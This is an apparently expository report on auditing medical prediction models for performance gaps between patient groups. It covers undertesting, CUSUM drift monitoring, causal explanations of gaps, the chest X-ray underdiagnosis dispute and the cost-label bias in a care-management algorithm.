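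*Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning*, a study of sepsis detection, describes how a model can make undertesting worse. Depending on how it handles missing data, a model may give a patient a low risk score because they have had few tests. A doctor reassured by the score delays testing, so the score stays low. According to the study, this is probably a risk with most existing sepsis models, since almost all use laboratory results and repeated vital signs. If staff order fewer tests for patients in group B, the model may miss their sepsis and the record may omit it, so the audit would count these patients as correctly scored as low risk.

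The same study found no significant link between its model's predictions and race, ethnicity or gender after accounting for sepsis, and no excess error for minority or non-male patients. These findings are reassuring only to the extent that sepsis diagnoses are complete in every group.

Equal testing isn't always enough, because the test may work less well for some patients, as with the pulse oximeters mentioned earlier. *KAISEN* cites a 2020 study in which oximeters missed dangerously low blood oxygen three times as often in Black patients as in White patients, reading 92% or more when a blood sample showed less than 88%. If a model used oximeter readings to predict low oxygen and an audit used them to confirm it, both would miss these patients.

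Auditors can look for undertesting by comparing how often each group is tested among patients with similar scores. If low-scoring patients in group B get blood cultures half as often as low-scoring patients in group A, the count of missed cases in group B is probably too low.

A hospital could also test a random tenth of the patients whom the model did not flag. Three cases in that sample would suggest 30 missed cases overall. With 70 flagged cases, this gives a sensitivity of 70%. Because three is a small number, however, the result is compatible with about 6 to 88 missed cases, and so with a sensitivity from 92% down to 44%.

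### Outcomes that the alerts have not touched

There are several ways to estimate what would have happened without the alerts.

| Method | What auditors must assume | Ethical cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silent running: the model scores patients but nobody sees the alerts | Patients and ordinary care will be much the same after launch | Staff miss warnings that might have helped |
| Historical control period: auditors score patients from before launch | Scores worked out afterwards match live ones, and little else has changed | Low, since no current patient loses an alert |
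| Withheld alerts: the hospital suppresses a random share | Staff do not learn of the risk from the model in another way | Chance decides who goes without a warning |
| Chart review: clinicians read the records and judge whether the event occurred | The notes contain the evidence, and reviewers treat all groups alike | More people read private notes |
| Statistical adjustment: untreated patients stand in for similar treated ones | The record contains everything that affected both treatment and outcome | No patient loses care, but a wrong result may leave a failure in place |

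Running the model silently, with its alerts hidden from clinicians, is easiest to justify before launch, when nobody knows whether the alerts help. Switching them off later for an audit is harder to justify, particularly if deaths fell when the alerts began. Even before launch, the outcomes reflect ordinary care, in which doctors spot and treat some patients without a model.

Withholding alerts at random gives the cleanest comparison, but in a small group it leaves patients without a warning and yields very little information. The hypothetical hospital flagged 71 patients in group B, 14 of whom had the event. Withholding a tenth of those alerts would leave seven patients without a warning, of whom one or two would be expected to have the event.

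Chart review can correct a wrong diagnosis code, but reviewers cannot find a case if the notes contain no sign of it. Deciding whether treatment prevented an event is also partly guesswork. *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Clinical Pages*, which built a model to predict deterioration from messages between hospital staff, relied on one reviewer to identify the events. The study checked the reviewer's list against patient transfers and emergency calls, but reports that some events may still be wrong or missing. It would be safer to use two reviewers who see neither the alert nor the patient's group.

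Statistical adjustment gives more weight to flagged patients who went untreated, so that they also represent similar patients who were treated. If patients of a given type had a 75% chance of treatment, each untreated one counts as four. The method fails if staff treat every flagged patient, because no untreated patients are left to reweight. It also fails if doctors base treatment decisions on something they don't record, such as how ill a patient looks.

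For most hospitals, a historical control period plus a chart review of a sample from each group seems the most practical combination. It places little burden on patients, and the two methods have different weaknesses.

### The CHARTwatch evaluation

CHARTwatch, an early-warning system on the general medicine wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, regularly predicts whether a patient will die in hospital or move to intensive care. Colacci, Pou-Prom, Siddiqi and colleagues published an evaluation of it in *JAMIA Open* in 2025. *Equity signals from a deployed early warning model*, a summary on HealthManagement.org, reports the results.

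The researchers compared patients treated before the launch with those treated while the system was in use, from late 2020 to mid-2022. They worked out afterwards which of the earlier patients the model would have classified as high-risk. They excluded admissions for COVID-19 or influenza and patients who were already receiving palliative or comfort care. To make the two groups comparable, they gave the most weight to patients who could plausibly have belonged to either.

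The groups were based on age, sex, homelessness and neighbourhood. A validated algorithm identified homeless patients from routine data. The neighbourhood measures covered material resources and the share of residents who were newcomers or belonged to racialised groups. Race, gender identity and language were missing from the records or unreliable, so the evaluation cannot show whether the model worked equally well for, say, Black and White patients. The neighbourhood comparisons cannot settle this, because they can hide a gap between people who live in the same neighbourhood.

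Sensitivity was broadly similar in all the groups. Specificity was lower in the oldest patients than in younger ones, but did not differ meaningfully by sex, homelessness or neighbourhood. Too few patients had the event for the researchers to examine combinations such as older homeless women.

The set response to a high-risk alert was for staff to reassess the patient and discuss the plan of care. After the model's launch, staff measured vital signs more often in every group and used more antibiotics. Steroid prescribing rose in several groups, including men and people from areas with more resources or fewer racialised and newcomer residents. MRI use fell, while use of other scans and intravenous fluids did not change consistently. The steroid result only hints at unequal treatment, because a significant rise in one group but not in another does not establish that the two groups differ. The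 extra vital sign measurements also matter for later audits, because they may change the data the model uses to calculate its scores.

The largest change was in code status orders, which record whether staff should attempt resuscitation if a patient's heart stops. The share of homeless patients with a new order rose from 2.7% to 27.5%, with no significant change among other patients. The summary describes this as an improvement, since the set response may have prompted conversations that homeless patients had previously missed. That is plausible, but an increase in orders does not show what patients chose or how well anyone explained the choice to them.

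Deaths in hospital among non-palliative patients fell from 2.1% to 1.6%. Changes in these deaths within the separate groups were not significant after correction for multiple testing, and neither overall deaths nor transfers to intensive care changed significantly. The fall might also have occurred because conversations about care led more dying patients to choose palliative care, which would lower the non-palliative death rate without anyone living longer.

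The comparison was not randomised, and its later period fell within the pandemic, so other changes in care could account for some of the results. The researchers could see that care changed after the launch, but they had no data on how clinicians responded to individual alerts. They therefore could not tell whether staff acted on alerts as readily for one group as for another, which determines how far each group's outcomes are distorted.

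### Gaps that change over time

A model that passes its first audit may fail a later one. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) cites a sepsis model whose alerts rose by 43% early in the pandemic, after which staff temporarily switched it off. Fairness drift occurs when a model's performance changes more over time for one group than for another.

Davis and colleagues studied 1.74 million operations on US veterans. They trained three models on data from 2013 to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then measured the models' performance every quarter from 2014 to 2023. They left one copy of each model unchanged and recalibrated the other whenever a monitoring program detected that its calibration had worsened across all patients. They recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model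 six times.

| Gap | Model left alone | Model updated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumonia, specificity, Black and White patients | Widened | Both groups improved, but the gap still widened |
| Readmission, specificity, women and men | Widened | Stayed near its original size |
| Mortality, specificity, women and men | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia, specificity, women and men | Widened | Little different from the model left alone |
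| Pneumonia, calibration, women and men | Narrowed, because predictions got worse for men | Stable, but larger in later years than in the model left alone |

The readmission model got worse overall, but the gap between Black and White patients stayed about the same. In the pneumonia model, specificity was about one percentage point higher for Black patients than for White patients in 2013, then fell faster for Black patients.

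The last row of the table shows why monitoring only the gap can mislead. Without updates, the model's gap between men and women narrowed because its predictions for men got worse. Updating helped men more than women, probably because men accounted for about 91% of the operations. The updated model therefore had a larger gap, but few hospitals would prefer the other one for that reason.

The study is exploratory. Davis and colleagues tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, though they used a stricter significance level of 1%. They also ran the models on past records, so the predictions did not affect anyone's treatment. The study is good evidence that gaps can widen or narrow, but it cannot show how often this happens with models in use.

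### Windows and the CUSUM rule

Repeated audits divide time into windows, such as quarters or blocks of 1,000 patients. A short window can reveal a problem sooner, but it contains fewer events, so its estimates are less precise, as already described for small groups. Even the veterans' data were too sparse to compare every racial group. They included 11,396 operations on Native American patients from 2014 to 2023, or about 290 a quarter. At the average death rate of 1%, that is roughly three deaths a quarter.

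Audit results also arrive late. An audit of 30-day readmissions has to wait a month after the last discharge in the period it covers, and Davis and colleagues left out the final quarter of 2023 for this reason.

Testing many windows separately, like testing many groups, makes a false alarm likely: the chance is 87% over 40 windows at the 5% level. A stricter test would miss small changes that persist. The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, handles this by adding up small excesses from one window to the next:

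C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + (S_t − μ₀) − κ).

S_t is the gap in window t and μ₀ is the usual gap, measured over a baseline period. Auditors subtract a small allowance κ in each window so that ordinary variation does not accumulate. An alarm sounds when C_t reaches a limit h. In the invented example below, the usual gap is 5 points, the allowance is 1 and the limit is 15.

| Window | Gap (points) | Added to the sum | C_t |
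| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 11 | 5 | 12 |
| 6 | 12 | 6 | 18, alarm |

The sum cannot fall below zero, so a long run of good windows does not delay a later alarm. This version detects only a widening gap. Auditors who also want to detect a narrowing gap, which may happen because performance in the better-off group is falling sharply, need a second sum in the other direction.

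An alarm does not identify what changed. If nurses become better at preventing events after the model's alerts in group B, the model's measured sensitivity for that group falls, and the alarm may go off even though the model is the same and patients are better off.

### False alarms against delay

*KAISEN* tested the CUSUM rule on synthetic patients, so the true moment of change was known. There were 48 runs, one for each of 16 diseases in each of three separately generated populations. Each run had 40 windows of 1,200 patients. The monitor tracked the equalized odds difference between commercially insured patients and those who were uninsured or had Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes.

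The first eight windows were the baseline, and κ was 0.005. The alarm limit was 4, 6 or 8 times the standard deviation of the gap in those windows, with a minimum of 0.15. From window 20, the simulation progressively lowered the scores of true cases in the disadvantaged group.

| Alarm limit | Changes detected, of 48 | Average delay when detected | False alarms | Average windows between false alarms |
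| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 standard deviations | 41 | 1.5 windows (about 1,800 patients) | 59 | 10 |
| 6 standard deviations | 40 | 2.5 windows (3,000 patients) | 27 | 21 |
| 8 standard deviations | 38 | 2.9 windows (about 3,400 patients) | 11 | 52 |

Raising the limit from lowest to highest removed four fifths of the false alarms, but the monitor missed three more changes, and a worsening model scored about 1,700 more patients on average before the alarm. The true increase in patients affected is larger, because the average leaves out the changes that the monitor never detected.

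The three populations differed widely, which these averages don't show. At the middle limit, all 27 false alarms came from one population and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. The population with the most missed changes had the noisiest baseline, which gave it the highest alarm limit. A hospital that copies another's limit could therefore get far more false alarms than it expects, or miss a real change. *KAISEN* recommends that each hospital decide in advance how many false alarms it can tolerate, set the limit on its own data, and set it again when its patients change. Three populations can only suggest a pattern, but the advice is sensible anyway. Eight windows are also a short baseline for estimating a standard deviation.

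Real hospitals will often have a harder task. The disadvantaged group made up about 30% of the synthetic patients, and the diseases were common. If the hypothetical hospital saw its 10,400 patients in a year, a window of 1,200 would last about six weeks and include about 46 patients from group B. Two of them would have the event, so sensitivity could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. For a group this small, a yearly review that combines several years of data is more realistic than an alarm.

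The number of patients per window should also stay fairly constant. Chance inflates the equalized odds difference more in smaller groups, so a fall in the number of group B patients could set off the alarm by itself.

### What a model update does to the series

After an update, the old baseline describes a model that the hospital no longer uses, so auditors need to re-estimate μ₀ and the alarm limit and restart the sum at zero. Otherwise, the monitor may raise an alarm just because the model changed, or the new version may start with a sum already close to the limit.

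Even a small update can change which patients a model flags. In the veterans' data, the sensitivity of the original readmission model rose over the years, while recalibration brought sensitivity below its starting level. Recalibration that moves all scores up or down leaves AUC unchanged, but at a fixed threshold the model flags more or fewer patients. Moving the threshold has the same effect, so it also needs a break in the series.

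The hospital can connect the two series by running the old and new versions on the same patients for a while and showing staff the alerts from only one. Any difference in the gap then comes from the versions, not from a change in the patients. The comparison still favours the silent version somewhat, because treatment prevents events among patients the visible version flags.

Retraining on recent records could also cause the group that benefited most from the alerts to lose them first. In the first table above, successful treatment reduced group A's events from 100 to 60. A model retrained on those records, with no information about the treatment, could learn that such patients are at low risk and stop flagging them.

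Updates therefore need a check by group before and after they go live. What to do when a check fails is less settled. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* lists three open questions: how to test for changes in fairness over time, how to update a model that has drifted, and when a change is serious enough to pause it. Pausing protects patients from a model's errors but also takes away its correct warnings, including those for the group it serves badly. A hospital can at least decide before launch how large a gap would lead it to pause the model, and who has the authority to do so.

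## What a performance gap does and does not show

A model can estimate every patient's risk correctly and still have a large gap in sensitivity between groups. In this invented example, each group has 1,000 patients, every patient's true risk is either 10% or 60%, and the model reports it correctly. It flags patients whose risk is above 50%.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients at 10% risk, not flagged | 800 | 900 |
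| Events among them, all missed | 80 | 90 |
| Patients at 60% risk, flagged | 200 | 100 |
| Events among them, all caught | 120 | 60 |
| Sensitivity | 120/200 = 60% | 60/150 = 40% |
| False positive rate | 80/800 = 10% | 40/850 = 4.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |

The gap arises because patients at 10% risk account for 40% of the events in group A and 60% in group B. The model misses all of these events because the patients fall below the threshold. Retraining on the same inputs cannot close the gap, since the predicted risks are already correct. An auditor who compared only false positive rates would think the model favoured group B.

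### Causal graphs of how groups differ

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) works out which measures should be equal across groups if a model is optimal. The paper defines an optimal model as one that reports, for every patient, the exact share of patients with the same inputs who have the event. It describes the differences between groups with causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects.

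The inputs lead to the outcome in some causal graphs, as smoking leads to a later heart attack, while in others the outcome leads to the inputs, as pneumonia changes an X-ray. In these graphs, some unrecorded factor, such as exposure to pollution, is distributed differently between the groups, and group membership is not itself a cause.

| Difference between the groups | Equal if the optimal model does not receive the group | Equal if it does |
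| --- | --- | --- |
| Covariate shift: the mix of inputs differs, but the same inputs mean the same risk | Event rate at each score | Event rate at each score |
| Outcome shift: the mix of inputs is the same, but the same inputs mean different risks | Neither | Event rate at each score |
| Label shift: events are commoner in one group, but look the same in both | Sensitivity and specificity | Event rate at each score |
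| Presentation shift: events are equally common, but look different | Neither | Event rate at each score |

The invented example above is a covariate shift. Label shift is the only row in the table where equal sensitivity is guaranteed, and only when the model's inputs do not reveal the patient's group. When they do, the model gives higher scores to patients in the group with more events, so it flags more of them at the same threshold. Pfohl and colleagues also combine the simple shifts into complex ones, which behave like outcome and presentation shift. In all of their graphs, the average performance of optimal predictions can still differ between groups on at least one measure.

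An auditor who knew the correct causal graph could predict which gaps to expect, but can seldom identify that graph from the records alone. Jones and Glocker (2025) point out in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* that opposing causal accounts can fit the same data equally well. To choose between them, the auditor needs to know how patients reach the hospital and how staff diagnose them.

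### Weighted evaluation and conditional independence tests

Pfohl and colleagues propose comparing each group with a version of the whole population that has been weighted to resemble it. Auditors choose a characteristic V to hold constant, such as the model's inputs or its score. They then give every patient i a weight equal to the chance that someone with that value of V belongs to group a:

w_i = Pr(group a | V_i).

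For sensitivity, the weighted figure is

M_a = Σ_i (w_i × F_i) / Σ_i w_i,

where the sums run over all patients with the event and F_i is 1 if the model flagged the patient and 0 otherwise. The test statistic T_a is the group's own sensitivity minus M_a.

In the invented example, let V be the score. Group B accounts for 900 of the 1,700 patients at 10% risk and 100 of the 300 at 60%, so the weights are 0.53 and 0.33. The 170 events at low risk then count as 90, and the 180 at high risk count as 60. Weighted sensitivity is 60/150, or 40%, the same as group B's, so the difference in scores explains the whole gap.

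Now suppose that the model is wrong about group B, and that patients there with a score of 10% really have a risk of 15%. Group B's sensitivity falls to 31%, but the weighted figure is 35%, so T_B is about −4 points and part of the gap remains unexplained. (The weighted population includes group B itself, which makes the difference smaller. Weighting group A alone would give 40% and a difference of 9 points.)

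Checking whether T_a differs from zero is a conditional independence test of whether group membership still carries information about scores and outcomes once V is known. If V is the score, the test shows whether patients with the same score have the same event rate in each group. If V is the set of inputs and the model does not receive the group, the test shows whether group membership helps predict the outcome beyond those inputs.

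A model can still be at fault when weighting accounts for the whole performance gap. Suppose a model underestimates the risk of everyone with anaemia, and anaemia is more common in group B. The model performs equally badly for patients with the same inputs in both groups, so weighting by the inputs accounts for the whole gap, even though a better model would shrink it. Weighting by the score can also leave no gap when the model is useless, like the earlier one that gave everyone in group B the same score of 5%.

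Medical images raise a further problem for this test. If an image reveals the group almost perfectly, the weights are close to 1 for the group's own members and close to 0 for everyone else, so the test compares the group with itself. Jones and Glocker found that models could identify a patient's sex with an AUC of at least 0.98 from chest X-rays, but only 0.64 from photographs of the retina. The test is therefore far more informative for the retinal photographs.

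### The experiments

Pfohl and colleagues first tried the method on simulated data, with 50,000 cases for training and 20,000 for testing in each setting. The results generally matched the theory. Including group membership as an input improved the model's predictions in every setting except covariate shift and one where the group could already be determined from the other inputs. Net benefit reflected the improvement, but sensitivity and specificity often moved in opposite directions, so neither was a reliable sign of a better model.

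They then used Californian census records from 2013 to 2018 to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 and whether a person on a low income had public health insurance. For income, differences in the inputs explained much of the variation in performance between racial and ethnic groups, and adding race and ethnicity to the model improved predictions only slightly. For insurance, the inputs generally did not explain the gaps, and adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group.

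One result in the income data looks like poor fit. The same score corresponded to a different event rate for the smallest group, "Other" (8,910 of about 950,000 people). Adding race and ethnicity as an input did not correct this, but training a separate model for the group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the shared model was trained on too few people from this group.

These experiments support the mathematics, but they include no clinical data, and nobody knows the true causal graph behind the census records. The experiments also use far more cases than most hospitals have.

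### Selection into the data

Everything so far assumes that the audited patients represent the patients for whom the hospital uses the model. An audit may leave out some of the patients the model was used for, for example because they moved to another hospital before the outcome was known.

Leaving patients out of an audit can change a gap even if every score stays correct. In the invented example, suppose the emergency department sends home half of group A's low-risk patients and the audit covers only admitted patients. Group A now has 40 missed events and 120 caught ones, so its sensitivity rises from 60% to 75%. The gap grows from 20 to 35 percentage points, although the model has not changed.

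This selection depends only on the inputs and the group, so the model's risks remain correct. Selection that depends on the outcome does more damage. In one simulation, Pfohl and colleagues kept 80% of the people without the event in both groups, but only half of those with it in the first group and a quarter in the second. Patients whose true risk is 50% would then appear to have a risk of 38% in the first group and 24% in the second. A model that learned this pattern would understate risk in both groups, more so in the second, but would appear perfectly calibrated in an audit on the same data.

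Weighting cannot repair this, because the missing patients are absent from both sides of the comparison. The supplement to the paper lists what survives each kind of selection:

- If selection depends only on the inputs or the group, an optimal model that knows both stays calibrated for all patients.
- If it depends only on the outcome, the same score still means the same risk in every group, but the score itself is wrong.
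- If it depends on the outcome together with the inputs or the group, neither property is guaranteed.

Auditors therefore need to know why patients are missing, and counting them is only a start.

### Equal performance with unequal harm

Equal performance figures across patient groups do not prove that a model is safe for everyone. Suppose 100 patients in group B are ill, but doctors diagnosed only 75 of them and recorded the rest as healthy. The table compares a model that copies the doctors' pattern of diagnosis with one that finds every case.

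| | Copies the doctors | Finds every case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded cases flagged | 75 of 75 | 75 of 75 |
| Unrecorded cases flagged | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Measured sensitivity | 100% | 100% |
| True sensitivity | 75% | 100% |
| Apparent false alarms among the ill | 0 | 25 |

If the records for group A are complete and neither model makes errors in that group, the audit finds no gap for the harmful model but finds excess false alarms for the good one.

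Jones and Glocker tested how easily models learn such a pattern. For eleven combinations of a medical image collection and a patient attribute, they relabelled a random 25% of one group's positive cases as negative, trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals, and tested them all on correct labels. Where the images revealed the group only weakly (an AUC below 0.9), accuracy did not fall significantly, because the models learned what disease looks like from the other group. Where the group was easier to recognise, accuracy fell more for the mislabelled group, and the other group was mostly unharmed. Chest X-rays reveal age, sex and race well, so models that read them are especially vulnerable to this kind of mislabelling.

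Even with perfect labels and equal sensitivity, one group can benefit less than another, because the benefit depends on what staff do after the model flags a patient. Staff may respond better to alerts about one group, as in the earlier example, or a drug may work less well for the other. Pfohl and colleagues limit their argument to settings where accurate prediction benefits every group. They consider that assumption reasonable when higher-risk patients gain more from the action and everyone who qualifies can receive it. A care programme with a waiting list does not meet the second condition.

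### The dispute over chest X-ray models

The argument about what a performance gap means became public over one influential finding, published in December 2021. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reported on models trained on three public collections with a total of 707,626 images: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford and ChestX-ray14 from the US National Institutes of Health.

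The researchers defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of diseased patients to whom the model gave the label "no finding", which means that an image has no recorded disease. In MIMIC-CXR, the only collection with data on race and insurance, this rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and those on Medicaid. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. In the National Institutes of Health data, the rate was highest for men and for people over 80, but the figure for the over-80s was based on very few images.

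Groups with more underdiagnosis generally had less overdiagnosis. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as evidence of selective underdiagnosis, since a model that was just noisier for some patients would make more errors of both types for those patients.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker objected in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022) that the same pattern could arise without a faulty model. The study they criticized had used a single threshold for groups that differed in age and disease. In CheXpert, for instance, "no finding" applied to 9% of Black women over 40 and 21% of those under 40. Such differences can raise one error rate and lower the other.

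That part of the objection does not always hold. According to Pfohl and colleagues' analysis, a difference in prevalence alone leaves sensitivity and specificity equal if disease looks the same in both groups and the model cannot tell the groups apart. The objection is plausible here because chest X-rays contain enough information about the patient for a model to tell the groups apart. It would be weaker for a model whose inputs contain little information about the patient's group.

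Bernhardt and colleagues also object, more fundamentally, that the training and test images came from random splits of the same collections, so any underdiagnosis by doctors would affect the labels in both. A model that had learned the doctors' bias might then show no gap, while a fair model might show one, as in the table above. Interpreting the observed gap as underdiagnosis requires assuming that the test labels are right, but then the training labels are right too, and the model cannot have learned its bias from them. The labels were also noisy. A program had extracted them from radiologists' reports, and its "no finding" label had an F1 score (which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value) of only 0.76 when checked against radiologists.

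Bernhardt and colleagues did not claim that the models were fair. In a separate comment, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) also called for adjustment. According to a short news report, *Diagnosis* (Lee, 2022), Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues replied that they agreed with several points, including those on prevalence, biased training data and the labelling program, but maintained that the datasets contain biases that developers must address before clinical use. Their critics could also accept that claim, which is narrower than the claim that the models themselves selectively underdiagnose.

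### What later X-ray studies add

Glocker, Jones and colleagues tested the objection in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023). They resampled the test images so that racial groups were the same size and had similar ages and disease rates, then measured the same models again. They also examined pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs.

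| | White, original | White, resampled | Black, original | Black, resampled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diseased but labelled "no finding", CheXpert | 20% | 20% | 23% | 20% |
| Diseased but labelled "no finding", MIMIC-CXR | 19% | 20% | 25% | 21% |
| Sensitivity for pleural effusion, CheXpert | 77% | 78% | 71% | 72% |
| Sensitivity for pleural effusion, MIMIC-CXR | 84% | 85% | 79% | 80% |

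Resampling removed the "no finding" gap in CheXpert and most of it in MIMIC-CXR, but the gap in detecting effusions barely changed. In CheXpert, AUC for effusions was also lower in Black patients than in White patients after resampling (0.85 against 0.87), so the model was worse at distinguishing Black patients with effusions from those without. In MIMIC-CXR, AUC was slightly higher in Black patients (0.90 against 0.89), so the gap there looks more like the result of a threshold that suits one group better than the other.

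Glocker and colleagues also tested each model on the other hospital's images. The gaps depended mostly on the test set rather than the training data, which suggests that the test set's composition caused them. The two datasets could still share a bias. If doctors in both cities missed disease in the same kinds of patients, neither swapping test sets nor resampling would reveal it.

Later studies continue to find gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that underdiagnosis rates in MIMIC-CXR differ by around 20 points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. One would expect disease rates to differ most by age, so this figure is hard to interpret without adjustment. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reports that mitigating differences in how the images were taken reduces underdiagnosis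 bias, which points to a cause that hospitals can address.

The dispute has weakened the explanation for the gaps, but the original measurements still hold. Much of the "no finding" gap between Black and White patients is due to which patients were in the test data. The effusion gap needs another explanation, and nobody can rule out biased labels unless experts reread the images.

### When case mix is itself an injustice

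Adjustment can explain away a gap that worse care caused. Suppose patients in group B get fewer blood tests because their clinics are underfunded. In the invented example, the 900 patients with a score of 10% might then include 100 whose estimated risk would have been 60% with full testing and 800 whose estimated risk would have been 3.75%. The average is still 10%, so the model is calibrated. With the tests, it would flag 200 patients in group B instead of 100, and sensitivity would rise from 40% to 80%. Weighting by the score fully explains the gap, even though 60 patients miss a warning that better care would have given them.

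Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that if a model misses disease more often in one group because disease is rarer there, members of that group are still at a disadvantage. One diagnostic algorithm for autism systematically underdiagnosed children from marginalised groups. *Developing an integrated algorithm to support autism diagnostic decisions* attributes the algorithm's failure on some fairness tests to the high prevalence of autism in the sample. Even if that explanation is correct, the missed diagnoses still put those children at a disadvantage.

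The objection is right that an adjusted figure cannot settle whether patients are treated fairly, but adjusting is still worthwhile because it helps to find the remedy. In the blood test example, only by separating the model's errors from differences in its inputs can the hospital learn that it would gain a great deal from more testing and nothing from retraining the model.

What to adjust for is partly an ethical choice. Jones and Glocker want experts to decide whether each causal path from group to outcome is fair. Few people would object to adjusting for age when comparing the sexes. Adjusting for the stage of disease is more open to objection if one group arrives at a later stage because doctors refer its members later. In one of Jones and Glocker's examples, referral policies for ultrasound vary from place to place. An audit can make this choice visible by publishing the unadjusted gap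 first, then each adjusted gap with the variables named.

### Checks that separate the causes

A hospital cannot tell from the literature which cause of a performance gap to expect. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a 2026 systematic review, classed 38% of the instances of bias it found as problems of data representation and 19% as problems of labels. These percentages show how often studies reported each problem, not how much of any gap it caused.

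The order of the checks matters because weighting and calibration curves are reliable only if the data include the right patients and record their outcomes correctly.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biased selection | Compare audited patients with everyone the model scored, by group, and trace a sample of those left out | Exclusions differ between groups, especially among patients who had the event |
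| Bad measurement | Have clinicians who cannot see the score or the group review a sample of cases and non-cases | Reviewers overturn more labels in one group |
| Poor model fit | Plot calibration by group, then test whether a model that knows the group, or a separate model for it, predicts better on new patients | The same score means different risks, or the new model has a higher net benefit |
| Different case mix | Weight by the inputs and then by the score, or resample to match age and event rate | The gap shrinks or disappears, and the checks for poor fit find nothing |

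A performance gap can have several causes at once, and some results have more than one possible explanation. A separate model for one group may predict better because the original fitted that group badly, or because the same inputs indicate a different risk in that group. A calibration gap may come from wrong labels. To check the labels used for X-ray models, auditors can also run two labelling programs on the same reports. *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification* found a disagreement rate of 39% for enlarged hearts in MIMIC-CXR and 14% in veterans' X-rays. Agreement between programs is weaker evidence than expert review, since both use the same report and will repeat a radiologist's mistake.

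The hypothetical hospital described earlier, with 20 events in group B, has too few patients for most of these methods. Weighting would make an already imprecise figure less precise, and a separate model for 400 patients would fit badly. But the model missed only six events in group B, so clinicians can read the charts for all six, and for a sample of the 100 missed events in group A, to look for late blood results, doubtful diagnoses or scores just below the threshold.

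## Audits that changed a model or patient care, and audits that did not

Few published audits have led to a documented change in a model, and fewer still to a measured change in patients' care. Of the five cases below, only the kidney formula has a known effect on patients, and its revision did not start with a subgroup audit. (The CHARTwatch evaluation measured how care changed after the system's launch, not after an audit.)

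| System | Difference between groups | What changed | Known effect on patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Care-management algorithm, US | Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score | The maker tested a new label; later use is unclear | None reported |
| Kidney function formula, US | A multiplier raised Black patients' results | New formula, and corrected waiting times | Earlier places on the transplant list |
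| REACH VET, US veterans | Some inputs favoured men | New version in June 2025 | None reported by sex |
| Two mortality models, Stanford | One model flagged few Hispanic patients | No reported change | None reported |
| SPARRA, Scotland | Error rates differed although calibration was good | None; the auditors advised against changing the score | None reported |

### The care-management algorithm

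Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra appointments and extra attention from nurses. Because places are expensive, the systems use commercial algorithms to help choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one of the most widely used of these algorithms at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if their score was above the 97th percentile, and asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

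The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the outcome it was built to predict, along with clinical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. Outsiders rarely get all of this for a commercial product.

The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, costs that year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. An audit that checked the scores only against costs would have found almost no difference in performance between the groups.

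The programme was meant for patients with the greatest health needs, so the researchers also compared health at equal scores. With R for the score, C for cost and H for the number of active chronic conditions, they found

E[C | R, Black] ≈ E[C | R, White], but E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, White].

At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score. These differences arose because the algorithm used cost as its label. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year than White patients' care, so an accurate prediction of cost understated Black patients' needs. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care,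 such as transport, work, mistrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

### What a different label would do

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

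The 46.5% figure measures the disparity, but it is a poor forecast of what a repaired algorithm would achieve. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which an algorithm has to predict. It also moved only Black patients above the cutoff, so equally ill White patients just below it stayed there. When the researchers trained new models on three different labels, the Black share of the highest-risk 3% changed less than in the simulation.

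| Label the model learned to predict | Black share of the highest-risk patients | Share of all costs they account for | Share of all active chronic conditions they account for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those it flagged. The new model found fewer of the most expensive patients and more of the sickest. That trade-off is reasonable for a programme meant to help sick people, though perhaps less attractive to an insurer trying to save money.

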